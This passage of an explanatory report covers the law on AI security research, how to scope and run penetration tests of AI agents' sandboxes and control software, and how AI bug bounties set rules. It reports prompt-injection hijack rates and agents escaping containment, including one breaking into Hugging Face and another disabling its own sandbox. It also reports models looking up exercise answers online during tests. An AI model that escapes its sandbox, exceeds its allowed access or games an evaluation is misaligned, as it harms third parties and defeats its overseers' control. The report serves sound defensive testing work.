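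The European Union has no common legal defence for security research. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires each member state to appoint a body to coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities, but leaves prosecution to national law. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt researchers who meet certain conditions, including reporting promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. The British cybersecurity industry regards Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium as less restrictive than the UK. Someone who tests a server in another country may have to comply with the laws of both countries.

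### Terms of service and account bans

Even if nobody sues or prosecutes, a vendor can close the researcher's account for breaking the terms of service. Those terms often forbid the behaviour that a tester needs to provoke, and a hosted agent is available only through an account.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or refund, who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. The company also blocked credit cards and email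 addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

Some of the seven already had safe harbours, but these covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. They might have covered a sandbox flaw, but usually not a test of what the model could be prompted to do. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues named Cohere and OpenAI as partial exceptions. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise, and OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of their proposal.

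The authors also thought that fear of bans was pushing researchers towards tamer subjects and away from topics such as models' use of tools. If so, agents would get less scrutiny than chatbots. The evidence is weak, because it comes from informal conversations with colleagues who had chosen to do such research. The authors acknowledged that this left out anyone who had been deterred altogether.

### What companies have promised

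Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with this promise. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, offer an independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith under either commitment.

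Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued for a safe harbor to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. The following February, in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) still found no major developer of foundation models that offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. The text, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, covers good-faith research on an AI system that the company owns or controls, if the researcher reports it while the programme is active. A company that adopts the statement promises to:

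- exempt the research, to a limited extent, from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it;
- take no legal action against the researcher and make no report to the authorities, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections;
- make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information.

HackerOne adapted its definition of good faith from the Justice Department's. It keeps the requirement to avoid harm but broadens the purpose, allowing researchers to investigate any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". That would include a model that obeys planted text while its software works correctly. Withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product may fall outside the definition. Researchers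 who are unsure whether something is allowed should ask the company first.

This is most of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but little of the technical one. A suspended researcher can cite the exemption from the terms of service to contest the suspension, but the statement doesn't guarantee an appeal or the return of the account. It is also unclear whether the statement covers a test that finds nothing, since the researcher then has no flaw to report.

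HackerOne says in its customer guidance that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively, but neither rule is in the statement itself. Companies must also opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes.

Large AI developers have mostly kept their own arrangements for outside testing. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI vets and commissions a network of outside testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its policy, Anthropic allowed outsiders to do only what was "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability existed, and asked them to coordinate with the company before publishing.

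### What a company's promise cannot do

Written permission from the company puts a researcher in a much stronger legal position, because the Justice Department doesn't charge people with unauthorised access if someone entitled to allow the access did so. But the company can't order a prosecutor to drop a case. A prosecutor could still argue that the researcher went beyond what the company allowed, or bring charges under a different law. In some countries, for example, it can be illegal to make an image generator produce certain pictures, even as a test.

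A company also cannot give permission on behalf of anyone else. HackerOne's statement explicitly does not bind third parties. This is a bigger problem for agents than for most software, because agents are built to reach other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI could authorise an evaluation of its own agents but not their break-in at Hugging Face.

A company can sometimes get a third party to promise not to take legal action against a researcher. If a report to GitHub's bug bounty affects another organisation, GitHub may pass on the substance, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the organisation's commitment not to take legal action. It won't share the researcher's name without written permission. This protects the researcher from the consequences of the report, but not from an organisation that has already noticed the test in its own logs and has made no such commitment.

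### One researcher, three targets

Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to know whether a coding agent can write files outside the folder assigned to it.

A researcher who wants to test an open-source agent on their machine needs permission from the machine's owner, which is their employer if it's a work laptop. They don't need the vendor's consent as long as they follow the software's licence, which may have conditions even if the code is free to download.

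The main uncertainty is where the model runs. Many open-source agents send their requests to a model on a vendor's servers, so the vendor's terms apply and its filters may flag the test. Running a model locally avoids this, which is one reason researchers in 2024 did so much of their testing on Meta's Llama 2. The researcher also has to keep a successful escape from reaching other people's computers, for example by disconnecting the machine from the network.

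When a vendor hosts the agent, the sandbox is on the vendor's servers, so the researcher needs the vendor's permission. An ordinary account permits the researcher to use the agent, but probably not to try to break out of its sandbox. The researcher should look for a bug bounty or disclosure policy that lists the agent and its sandbox as systems people may test. A badge showing that the vendor has adopted HackerOne's safe harbour statement isn't enough, because the statement doesn't add any systems to that list.

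Even with permission, the researcher may not know how far they can go after escaping the sandbox. They might be able to reach other customers' files, and the vendor may rent its servers from a cloud company that hasn't agreed to the test. The researcher can reduce the first risk by opening two accounts, if the vendor allows it, and trying to reach only a harmless file in the second, though an automatic filter might still suspend both accounts.

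It is also uncertain who has "accessed" the server if the agent leaves the sandbox by itself. US prosecutors have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly, which would be hard if the researcher had only asked the agent to tidy up some code, and much easier if the researcher had told it to escape.

**A hosted agent connected to someone else's server.** Suppose the agent can also write to an online bug tracker run by another company, and the researcher wants to know whether the agent can change projects it shouldn't touch. The researcher needs permission from both the agent's vendor and the company that runs the tracker, because the vendor's safe harbour doesn't cover what happens on the tracker. If the projects belong to an employer or client, the researcher should ask them too.

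The simplest solution is for the researcher to set up a private server that imitates the tracker and connect the agent to it. The researcher then needs only the vendor's permission. The test can show whether the agent's control software lets a forbidden request out, but not whether the real tracker would have rejected it. To find that out, the researcher has to ask the tracker's operator. The two companies may also disagree about which of them has the flaw, and a safe harbour from one doesn't stop the other from suing.

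### Attackers who claim to be researchers

The main objection to broad protection is that criminals would claim it. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to create a research defence. One speaker called it naïve at a time of AI and high-volume attacks, and warned of a "perverse incentive" that would let people with malevolent intent go free (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The British government also worries about giving attackers legal cover.

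Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what a person did, judged afterwards. The safe harbour's conditions would exclude someone who stole data or kept a flaw secret to exploit it. This is persuasive for lawsuits and prosecutions, where a court can examine logs and messages. The British industry adds that none of the countries with less restrictive laws has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. That is somewhat reassuring, though the industry wants the reform.

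The answer works less well for account bans. A vendor's filter has to act while the test is running, and a researcher and an attacker may type the same thing. If the vendor spared everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance. Each organisation would get traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Independent researchers might struggle to find a sponsor, and Longpre's group saw a risk that companies would accept only a few partners. The group's alternative, a transparent appeals process, is open to everyone but helps only after the ban has interrupted the work.

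The British accreditation rule is also an attempt to identify trustworthy people in advance. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that such requirements "criminalise the individual, not the act". A chartered professional can still misuse a flaw that a hobbyist might report responsibly. Only about 300 people qualify, so the rule would exclude far more honest researchers than it could plausibly exclude criminals.

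Companies can also write conditions that protect themselves. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM", and a company could describe an accurate but embarrassing report as harmful. This is a good reason not to let the company be the only judge of good faith.

The other objection is that even a well-meaning tester could expose a user's email, files and passwords, because the agent may have access to them. The conditions that Longpre and colleagues proposed forbid researchers from deliberately accessing other people's data. If a vulnerability exposes some anyway, researchers must stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

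The British proposal is stricter, since researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it. System owners routinely ask for proof before they act, so many would ignore the report. The rule would especially hamper tests of agents, because a researcher who has to stop after one success can't report a success rate. If researchers only have to stop when they come across other people's data, they can repeat the test a hundred times in their own accounts without exposing anyone's data.

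## Planning and running a commissioned penetration test

A company that hires testers to attack its own agent can give them the permission that outside researchers have to ask for. It then has to decide what the testers should attack, how far they may go and what a clean result would mean. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, is still the classic reference for this work. The owner and the testers agree on a scope and rules, the testers attack and report, the owner makes repairs, and the testers check the repairs.

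Each stage needs some changes when the target is an agent's control software. In some tests the agent plays the attacker, and it might not follow the rules that a human tester would sign.

### The claim and the adversary

For an ordinary system, the scope is largely a list of machines and network addresses. That isn't enough for an agent, because the owner and the testers may still disagree about what the software on those machines should prevent. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an association of security vendors and testing laboratories, advises testers to judge a product by the protection its vendor claims for it.

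A claim is specific enough if a tester can tell in advance what would refute it. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that rents out sandboxes for agents' code, published a good example when it opened a bug bounty in August. Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a small virtual machine. It treats only the virtual machine as the security boundary, so a tester who escapes the container but stays inside the virtual machine hasn't refuted anything. Vercel assumes that the code is hostile and already controls everything inside the virtual machine. It also claims that a filter outside the virtual machine blocks traffic to any destination the customer hasn't approved.

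The plan should also name the adversary. NIST's draft classification of attacks on AI agents (2026) sorts attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a coding agent, an outsider who can edit one web page is weaker than one who can edit the project's files. If the adversary is the agent itself, the testers don't need the model. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange project of the software-security nonprofit OWASP, recommends sending requests straight to the permission checks and warns that a rule found only in the model's instructions won't hold against prompt injection.

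A prompt-injection test doesn't necessarily cover both adversaries, the outside attacker and the agent itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA ("super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI). It concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The definition leaves out prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is following somebody's instructions. A company that tests only for prompt injection has therefore not tested for control incidents.

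OWASP AI Exchange divides the target into four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure (including credentials and logs), and the messages between agents. A small budget may not cover all four. OWASP AI Exchange says the report should list what the testers left out, because "coverage gaps are findings".

### An isolated copy and a list of forbidden systems

Scarfone and colleagues (NIST, 2008) define rules of engagement as "the detailed guidelines and constraints" that the parties settle before a test. These rules allow testers to do things that the owner's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a system. Scarfone and colleagues also want owners to write down which activities are prohibited and which systems are off limits. Their example is a payroll database that a company can't risk disrupting.

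They also suggested testing on copies of the systems in daily use. This matters more with agents, because an agent that escapes during a test can reach any system next to the sandbox. AMTSO rules out real customer records, working credentials and live user accounts. The testers should run imitations of any outside services the agent needs, and can put decoy credentials where the real ones would be. A decoy key gives no access, but if an imitation server receives it, the testers know that it left the sandbox.

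The test copy has to match the production system in everything that affects the result. OWASP AI Exchange calls for the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. If the copy has fewer connectors than the real agent, for example, it has fewer routes to outside systems, and a clean result will make the product look safer than it is.

When the tester is an AI agent, the owner needs to enforce the list of forbidden systems, not just provide it as they could to a human tester. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving the agent clear instructions about its scope and also restricting its network access with an allowlist and a monitored gateway. They tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

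The test should also run inside a barrier separate from the one being tested. If the sandbox that the testers are attacking is the only barrier between the agent and the internet, an escape becomes a real incident, as it did at Hugging Face.

The agent's owner may then have to pay for the damage. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded a security company, expects existing US and European law to make the operator liable if an agent escapes and breaches a third party, even if another company supplied the model (quoted in Lyons, 2026, *Excuses like 'AI did it' don't exist*). This is one lawyer's opinion, but it supports Scarfone and colleagues' advice to get written consent from the owner of any outside network involved in the test.

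NIST, NSA and CISA want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. But they would use AI attackers only where the AI couldn't harm critical systems if it strayed out of scope.

Agents with internet access sometimes look up test answers. CAISI, a NIST centre that evaluates AI models, examined runs of Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise using material from the internet, and one case in which OpenAI's o3 did so.

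### Stopping the test

Scarfone and colleagues asked owners to define an incident in advance, name the people to call, and decide who may restart the test. Often only the work on the affected systems has to stop. This arrangement relies on testers who notice something is wrong and answer the phone, but an agent may take hundreds more steps while people are still discussing the first alarm.

The plan therefore needs stop conditions that a simple program can check. The program could end the run if traffic heads outside the test network, if logging stops, or if anything the agent started is still running after its session closes. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend automated enforcement and a way to block or terminate the agent quickly. The emergency stop has to be outside the software under test. In DeepSeek Harness, the agent could turn off its own sandbox, and it might also have been able to turn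 off an emergency stop built into the same control interface.

A named person should also be able to halt the run without asking the project's manager, who may have a deadline to meet. It makes sense to rehearse the halt before the test, because a broken switch might otherwise go unnoticed until an escape. The agencies want operators to verify and strengthen containment before work resumes. They also want executives to be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

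Another advantage of fixed stop conditions, such as a rule about network addresses, is that they don't depend on a model's judgement. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone.

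### How much to tell the testers

In black-box testing, the testers know nothing about the system's internals. In white-box testing, they know a great deal and may have the source code, permission rules and configuration. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) adds grey-box testing, in which the testers have some of this information.

Black-box testing more realistically imitates an outsider who starts with no knowledge of the product. It can also show whether the owner's staff notice an attack they weren't expecting. But the testers spend much of their paid time working out how the product is built, and if they find nothing, the owner can't tell whether the software is sound or the testers ran out of time. Scarfone and colleagues point out that real attackers have no deadline.

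A full-knowledge test is usually the better choice for control software. Many agent programs are open source or run on the user's own machine, so attackers can study them for as long as they like. The agent may be able to study its surroundings too. Vercel's chief technology officer directed a model with no safeguards at the company's sandbox. The model mapped the virtual machine's kernel and built a replica for experiments, though it didn't escape.

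White-box testing gives an owner little information about how much work an outsider would need to do. To find out, the owner can withhold the source code for the first few days and then hand it over. The reverse order doesn't work, because testers can't forget what they have read. For attacks meant to fool a classifier, such as a monitor, OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting with full knowledge if an attacker could realistically obtain it. Testing without that knowledge is necessary only if the testers haven't already found an attack that would do unacceptable harm.

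### Reading results that vary from run to run

A result is hard to interpret unless the testers record what they tested. AMTSO's list of what to record includes the version of the agent program, the model and its settings, the security product's version and policies, and the tools and permissions available. A change in any of these can change the result. Testers should also reset the agent's memory and files between runs, unless they are testing whether an attack can persist.

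Before crediting the control software with stopping an attack, the testers should check that the attack works with the software switched off. AMTSO suggests doing this before and after the main test, because the company that hosts the model may update it in the meantime. If the model refuses to cooperate with the attack, the testers should count the refusal separately, since the control software had nothing to stop.

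Suppose the testers make 60 attempts and none gets through. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 clean attempts is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

so *p* is about 0.049, or 4.9%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) At 10,000 sessions a day, a failure rate of 4.9% would mean 487 failures a day.

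| Attempts, none successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day in 10,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% | 3,123 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. The table shows only what the test fails to rule out.

The row for 8 attempts applies if the model refused in 52 of the 60 attempts, because the monitor then judged only the other 8. A report that "the product stopped all 60 attacks" would be true of the model and the monitor together, but the monitor's own failure rate could be as high as 31%. If a later model refused less often, the owner would be relying on the monitor.

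The last column assumes that every session is like the test. If the testers planted hostile text in every attempt, but only one real session in 1,000 contains any, 10 sessions a day are at risk. A 4.9% failure rate would then mean about one failure every two days.

Repeating a test is useful for measuring the model and any monitor that is itself a model. An ordinary network filter should treat the same request the same way every time, so testers learn little more from sending one request 60 times than from sending it once. They would learn more by sending 60 different requests and reading the filtering code.

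### Attackers who adapt

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. They may not, because an attacker whose attempt fails can change it and try again, then reuse whatever works in as many sessions as possible.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a particular model. CAISI tested agents running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 by placing malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and measured them on tasks that had been held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Any bound calculated from the old attacks would have been far too low, and more attempts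 with them would have made it look more precise without correcting it.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so some cases must have been much harder than others. An average can therefore hide both a near-certain attack and a nearly hopeless one. Harm also varies between tasks, and OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a severe outcome because testers rarely saw it.

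CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. They averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so 60 failed attempts would have been weak evidence that a model was safe.

Testers should have time to revise their attacks after seeing them fail. If they still find nothing, the report can describe their effort, for example by saying that three people with the source code spent ten days trying to get a file out and failed. From this the owner can judge roughly what kind of attacker the software withstood, though not its failure rate. Japan AISI also has reservations about any test that finds nothing, because real attackers don't share the testers' limits of time and money.

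### Retesting

After the owner repairs a flaw, the testers repeat the attack. One failed attempt may be enough to show that a repair works in ordinary software, but it may show almost nothing with an agent. If the original attack succeeded in 10% of runs, a single repeat would fail 90% of the time even if the owner had changed nothing. The testers would need 29 failures in a row before the chance of such a streak with the flaw still present fell below 5%.

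A retest limited to the reported case can also miss the cause. Scarfone and colleagues recommend looking for the root cause of each flaw. In DeepSeek Harness, a fix that blocked only the request OX Security had demonstrated could have passed a narrow retest, while other requests could still have exploited the program's trust in its callers. A good retest tries variations of the reported attack and checks other places where the programmers might have made the same mistake.

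Owners also need to retest when the model changes, even if the control software has not, because a stronger model may find a gap that its predecessor missed. They cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to hijack, because CAISI found that resistance to hijacking in the contest did not consistently increase with capability. New tools, permissions or allowlist entries are reasons to retest too.

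Automatically rerunning old attacks with each release is a cheap way for the owner to catch flaws that have come back. But people also have to keep devising new attacks. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, yet new ones still succeeded. The Cloud Security Alliance wants red teaming of agents to become "a continuous function". Few companies could afford to commission a full test after every update, so it would be reasonable to save those for a new model or a major redesign.

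### How a test can mislead

An owner can get a good report by leaving the weak part out of scope. A sandbox that covers only shell commands may pass a thorough test while the agent's file-editing tools, which work outside it, go unexamined. Exclusions are sometimes legitimate. Vercel excluded escapes that go no further than the virtual machine, but it had also told customers not to treat the container as a security boundary. An exclusion misleads if the owner still promises protection for the untested part.

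The settings can mislead in the same way. Scarfone and colleagues observed that administrators sometimes tighten a system before a test and loosen it afterwards, and suggested occasional unannounced tests. Readers of a report on an agent can compare the recorded settings with the defaults. They should also check whether the testing included harmless tasks. A monitor that blocks everything will stop every attack, but users will soon switch it off, which is why AMTSO wants testers to report wrongly blocked tasks separately.

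Commissioned testers also have the conflict of interest that Longpre and colleagues saw in evaluators selected by a company. Those who hope for another contract have a reason to be lenient. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend independent outside auditors. Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established security firms instead. Those firms may have more experience with break-ins, but they would be working for the same clients. Even AMTSO's draft has contributors from companies that sell security products, though it tells testers not to give any one vendor's test cases too much weight.

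Paying testers a fixed fee, whatever they find, removes only part of the pressure on them. The contract can also let them publish the scope, the settings and the list of untested parts once the owner has repaired any flaws, so that the owner can't advertise a clean result without those details.

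## Running a bug bounty for AI agents

Unlike a penetration test, a bug bounty costs little in rewards if nobody finds anything, and it can attract specialists no single testing firm employs. But the agent's owner gives up control over who searches, where they look and for how long. The owner can influence these choices only through the rules, which set out what people may attack, what they must prove, what a finding earns and who judges it.

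Bug bounty rules are harder to write for AI agents than for websites and phones, where vendors can borrow rules that have worked for years. An agent vendor has to decide whether it counts as a bug when a model follows instructions planted in text it reads, and a demonstration that worked for the finder may fail when the vendor tries it.

### What AI vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how AI companies had dealt with these problems. They sampled vendors from nine AI product categories maintained by the market research company Gartner. Removing duplicates left 264, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

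The researchers looked for each vendor's rules in security.txt files (a standard place to list where to report a website's flaws), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through web searches. They found 168 policies and divided the text into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, they sorted 422 passages by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025.

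Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Another 21 offered little more than an email address. About 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 40% ran a bug bounty, though ten of those programmes were invitation-only. Some of the 96 may have had a channel that the researchers missed, but an outsider who found a flaw would probably have missed it too. Data-science platforms lacked a channel most often, at 68%, compared with 8% of model providers.

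Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI in their rules, but a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet Cursor had fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as "silent" because their policies didn't mention AI. They classed another 46 as "proactive" because those vendors told finders what to do with AI reports, and 103 as "restrictive". Nearly all the restrictive vendors had no reporting channel, and only seven explicitly refused AI reports.

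The table shows how often the policies put six kinds of finding in or out of scope.

| Kind of finding | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of a system's security, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
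| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The sample is small enough that one more vendor accepting jailbreaks would raise that share from 27% to 36%. But the overall pattern is clear, and it favours people who test control software. Vendors mostly accept reports of a broken security rule, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. They disagree much more about cases where the software worked but the model did something undesirable.

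The vendors gave several reasons for excluding findings. Eight said the finding had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

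These reasons make more sense for a chatbot than for an agent. In prompt injection, the attacker and the victim are different people, so the harm isn't confined to the attacker's own session. And even when a vendor can't stop a model from following planted text, some reports could still lead to useful fixes in the control software, such as removing the agent's access to a key.

Piao and colleagues could compare pay across 33 programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than for the most severe conventional one.

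Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest. That is roughly one in five of all 264 vendors. Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to promise a response within a stated time (65% against 31%). Mentioning AI probably didn't cause either difference, since companies with well-developed programmes tend to have all of these clauses.

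The researchers also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database depends heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a sandbox flaw that a vendor quietly fixed, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that bounties neglect the most dangerous flaws. Piao and colleagues advised vendors to monitor safety problems through separate channels and didn't argue for including them in bounties.

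### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI was one of the vendors that sent reports of model problems to a separate channel without rewards. It argued that these problems weren't standalone vulnerabilities it could fix directly. It partly reversed this position on 25 March 2026 by opening a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without being security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

For agents, the new programme covers planted text that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It also covers an agent that performs a prohibited action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm. The last category doesn't require an attacker, so it could include agents that overstep their limits unprompted. Anyone who tests MCP connectors must also follow the outside service's terms, because OpenAI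 can't waive them.

Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. It also runs private programmes for particular dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biosafety challenge.

Flaws that let someone use data or functions beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's older security bounty. A report of an agent switching off its own sandbox, as in DeepSeek Harness, would probably go there, while a report of an agent sending a user's email to an attacker because of planted text would go to the safety bounty. Some reports will involve both a manipulated model and a weak permission check. The two teams share triage and can move reports between the programmes.

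A finder's pay can depend heavily on the choice of programme. OpenAI's safety bounty paid at most $7,500, for a report that described a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommended remedies, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news report on the launch. The security bounty pays much more, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical vulnerability in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

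A leaked email harms the user just as much whether the model or the permission check was at fault. But the top reward for a hijack that depends only on the model may be a quarter or less of that for one that involves a software flaw. This encourages finders to look for the software flaw behind a hijack, which is useful if there is one, but it also makes hijacks that depend only on the model less attractive to study.

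OpenAI's first bug bounty paid between $200 and $20,000 (*Bug Bounty Program*). In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). The November 2026 increase kept that base maximum but raised the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. This probably matters more to most finders than a higher maximum, because few of them can expect to discover an exceptional vulnerability.

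OpenAI also began paying more for high-quality reports and to finders who keep contributing. It applied the new ranges to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and topped up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. Otherwise, finders who reported promptly would have earned less than those who waited.

Other large developers have set different rules for which reports they accept. By August 2025, according to Piao and colleagues, Anthropic was asking for reports on model safety and had expanded its bounty to improve its safeguards. Google had a separate programme for abuse risks and rated reports by impact and probability. Microsoft had a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities and had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to adjust rewards. Microsoft defined one kind of eligible attack as an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected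 output". An agent's failures are often not deterministic, so a programme also has to decide how reliably an attack must work to qualify.

### How often an attack has to work

For reports that planted text can hijack an agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This excludes flukes and lets the vendor check a report with only a few runs. If an attack works half the time, the vendor has about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in five runs.

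An attack that works less often can still be dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The table applies the same reasoning to other success rates. Its last column supposes that 10,000 users' agents each read the planted text once.

| Success rate per attempt | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance of success in 20 attempts | Expected hijacks among 10,000 agents |
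| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | Over 99.99% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 88% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 18% | 100 |

The figures for repeated attempts assume that the attempts are independent, which may not be true. When CAISI repeated its attacks on agents, the success rate rose by much less than independence would predict. The last column doesn't need that assumption. An attacker who plants text on a popular page can expect about 1,000 hijacks from an attack with an average success rate of 10%, even if it always works against some agents and always fails against others.

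A threshold also needs a stated number of runs, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. Suppose the vendor tries each attack ten times and accepts it if at least five attempts succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail this check 38% of the time, while one with a rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time. Two finders with equally good attacks could get different results by chance. The vendor might also update the model between the finder's test and its own.

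Paying according to both the harm and the success rate would be fairer, and finders could document the success rate with logs. A vendor could keep the 50% requirement for minor harms and drop it for irreversible ones, such as leaking a key or deleting backups. Attacks that succeed less often would take longer to check, so the vendor might waive the requirement only for reports that demonstrate serious damage.

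OpenAI applies the threshold only to attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks the agent. A similar rule would make little sense for a sandbox or permission check. A permission check that fails once in a thousand requests because of a timing error is still broken, and an agent that makes many requests will eventually get through.

### The Vercel Sandbox challenge

Vercel's two-week challenge in August 2026 avoided most of these difficulties because it tested only the sandbox. Participants could run their own hostile code and try to escape, without having to persuade a model to do anything.

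The challenge opened on 18 August, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, linked the challenge to that incident and to other agents that breached containment during tests at Anthropic and Meta.

Vercel put two boundaries in scope. A participant could break the compute boundary by escaping the virtual machine, or by reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox. They could break the network boundary by defeating the firewall that runs outside the virtual machine, for example to reach a forbidden destination or obtain a protected credential.

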